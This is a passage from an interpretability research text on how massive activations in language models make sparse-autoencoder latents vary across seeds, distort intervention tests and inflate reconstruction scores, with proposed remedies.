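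They trace this to massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, often at the first token of a text. Because of them, 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lies along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE has to reconstruct this component well to get a low error, and a TopK SAE can do so in many ways.

Suppose the component has size 100 and points along $(1, 0)$. One latent with that direction can reconstruct it with an activation of 100. Two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ and activations of 83.3 do equally well:

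$$83.3 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) + 83.3 \times (0.6,\ -0.8) = (100,\ 0)$$

Each seed can settle on a different set of such latents. In every model, they made up only about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred. They look important because they cancel each other's sideways parts, so removing one latent of the pair leaves $(50, -66.7)$, a large push in a direction the model's activation never had. In four models, removing only the sideways part of the top latents caused 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latents. Intervention tests can therefore be misleading, since a latent can have a large effect on the output without representing anything the output depends on.

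An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its activation is 100, while the activations in the alternative total 166.7. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss in GPT-2 raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the component before training the SAE and add it back to the output afterwards, which raised recurrence in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The problem and the remedy concern only part of the dictionary. Across the whole dictionary, 44–68% of latents recurred even after the correction.

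Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. If a share $w$ of the variance lies along the main component and the SAE reconstructs that part almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained share. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main component.

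None of the ten models is a small transformer trained on a game or a grammar, so we don't know how common the problem is in such models. A researcher can check for it by computing the share of variance along the first principal component. Leaving out the first token sometimes solves the problem. It reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

A single extreme activation can greatly lower a match score. Suppose a variable is true on 500 of 1,000 inputs, and a latent has an activation of 1 on all of those, 100 on one input where it is false, and 0 elsewhere. The latent's correlation with the variable is only 0.13, the level expected from the best of 4,096 unrelated latents. Its F1 is 0.999 with the threshold at zero, but drops to zero with the threshold at a tenth of its maximum activation, because the latent then counts as on only for the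 one false input.
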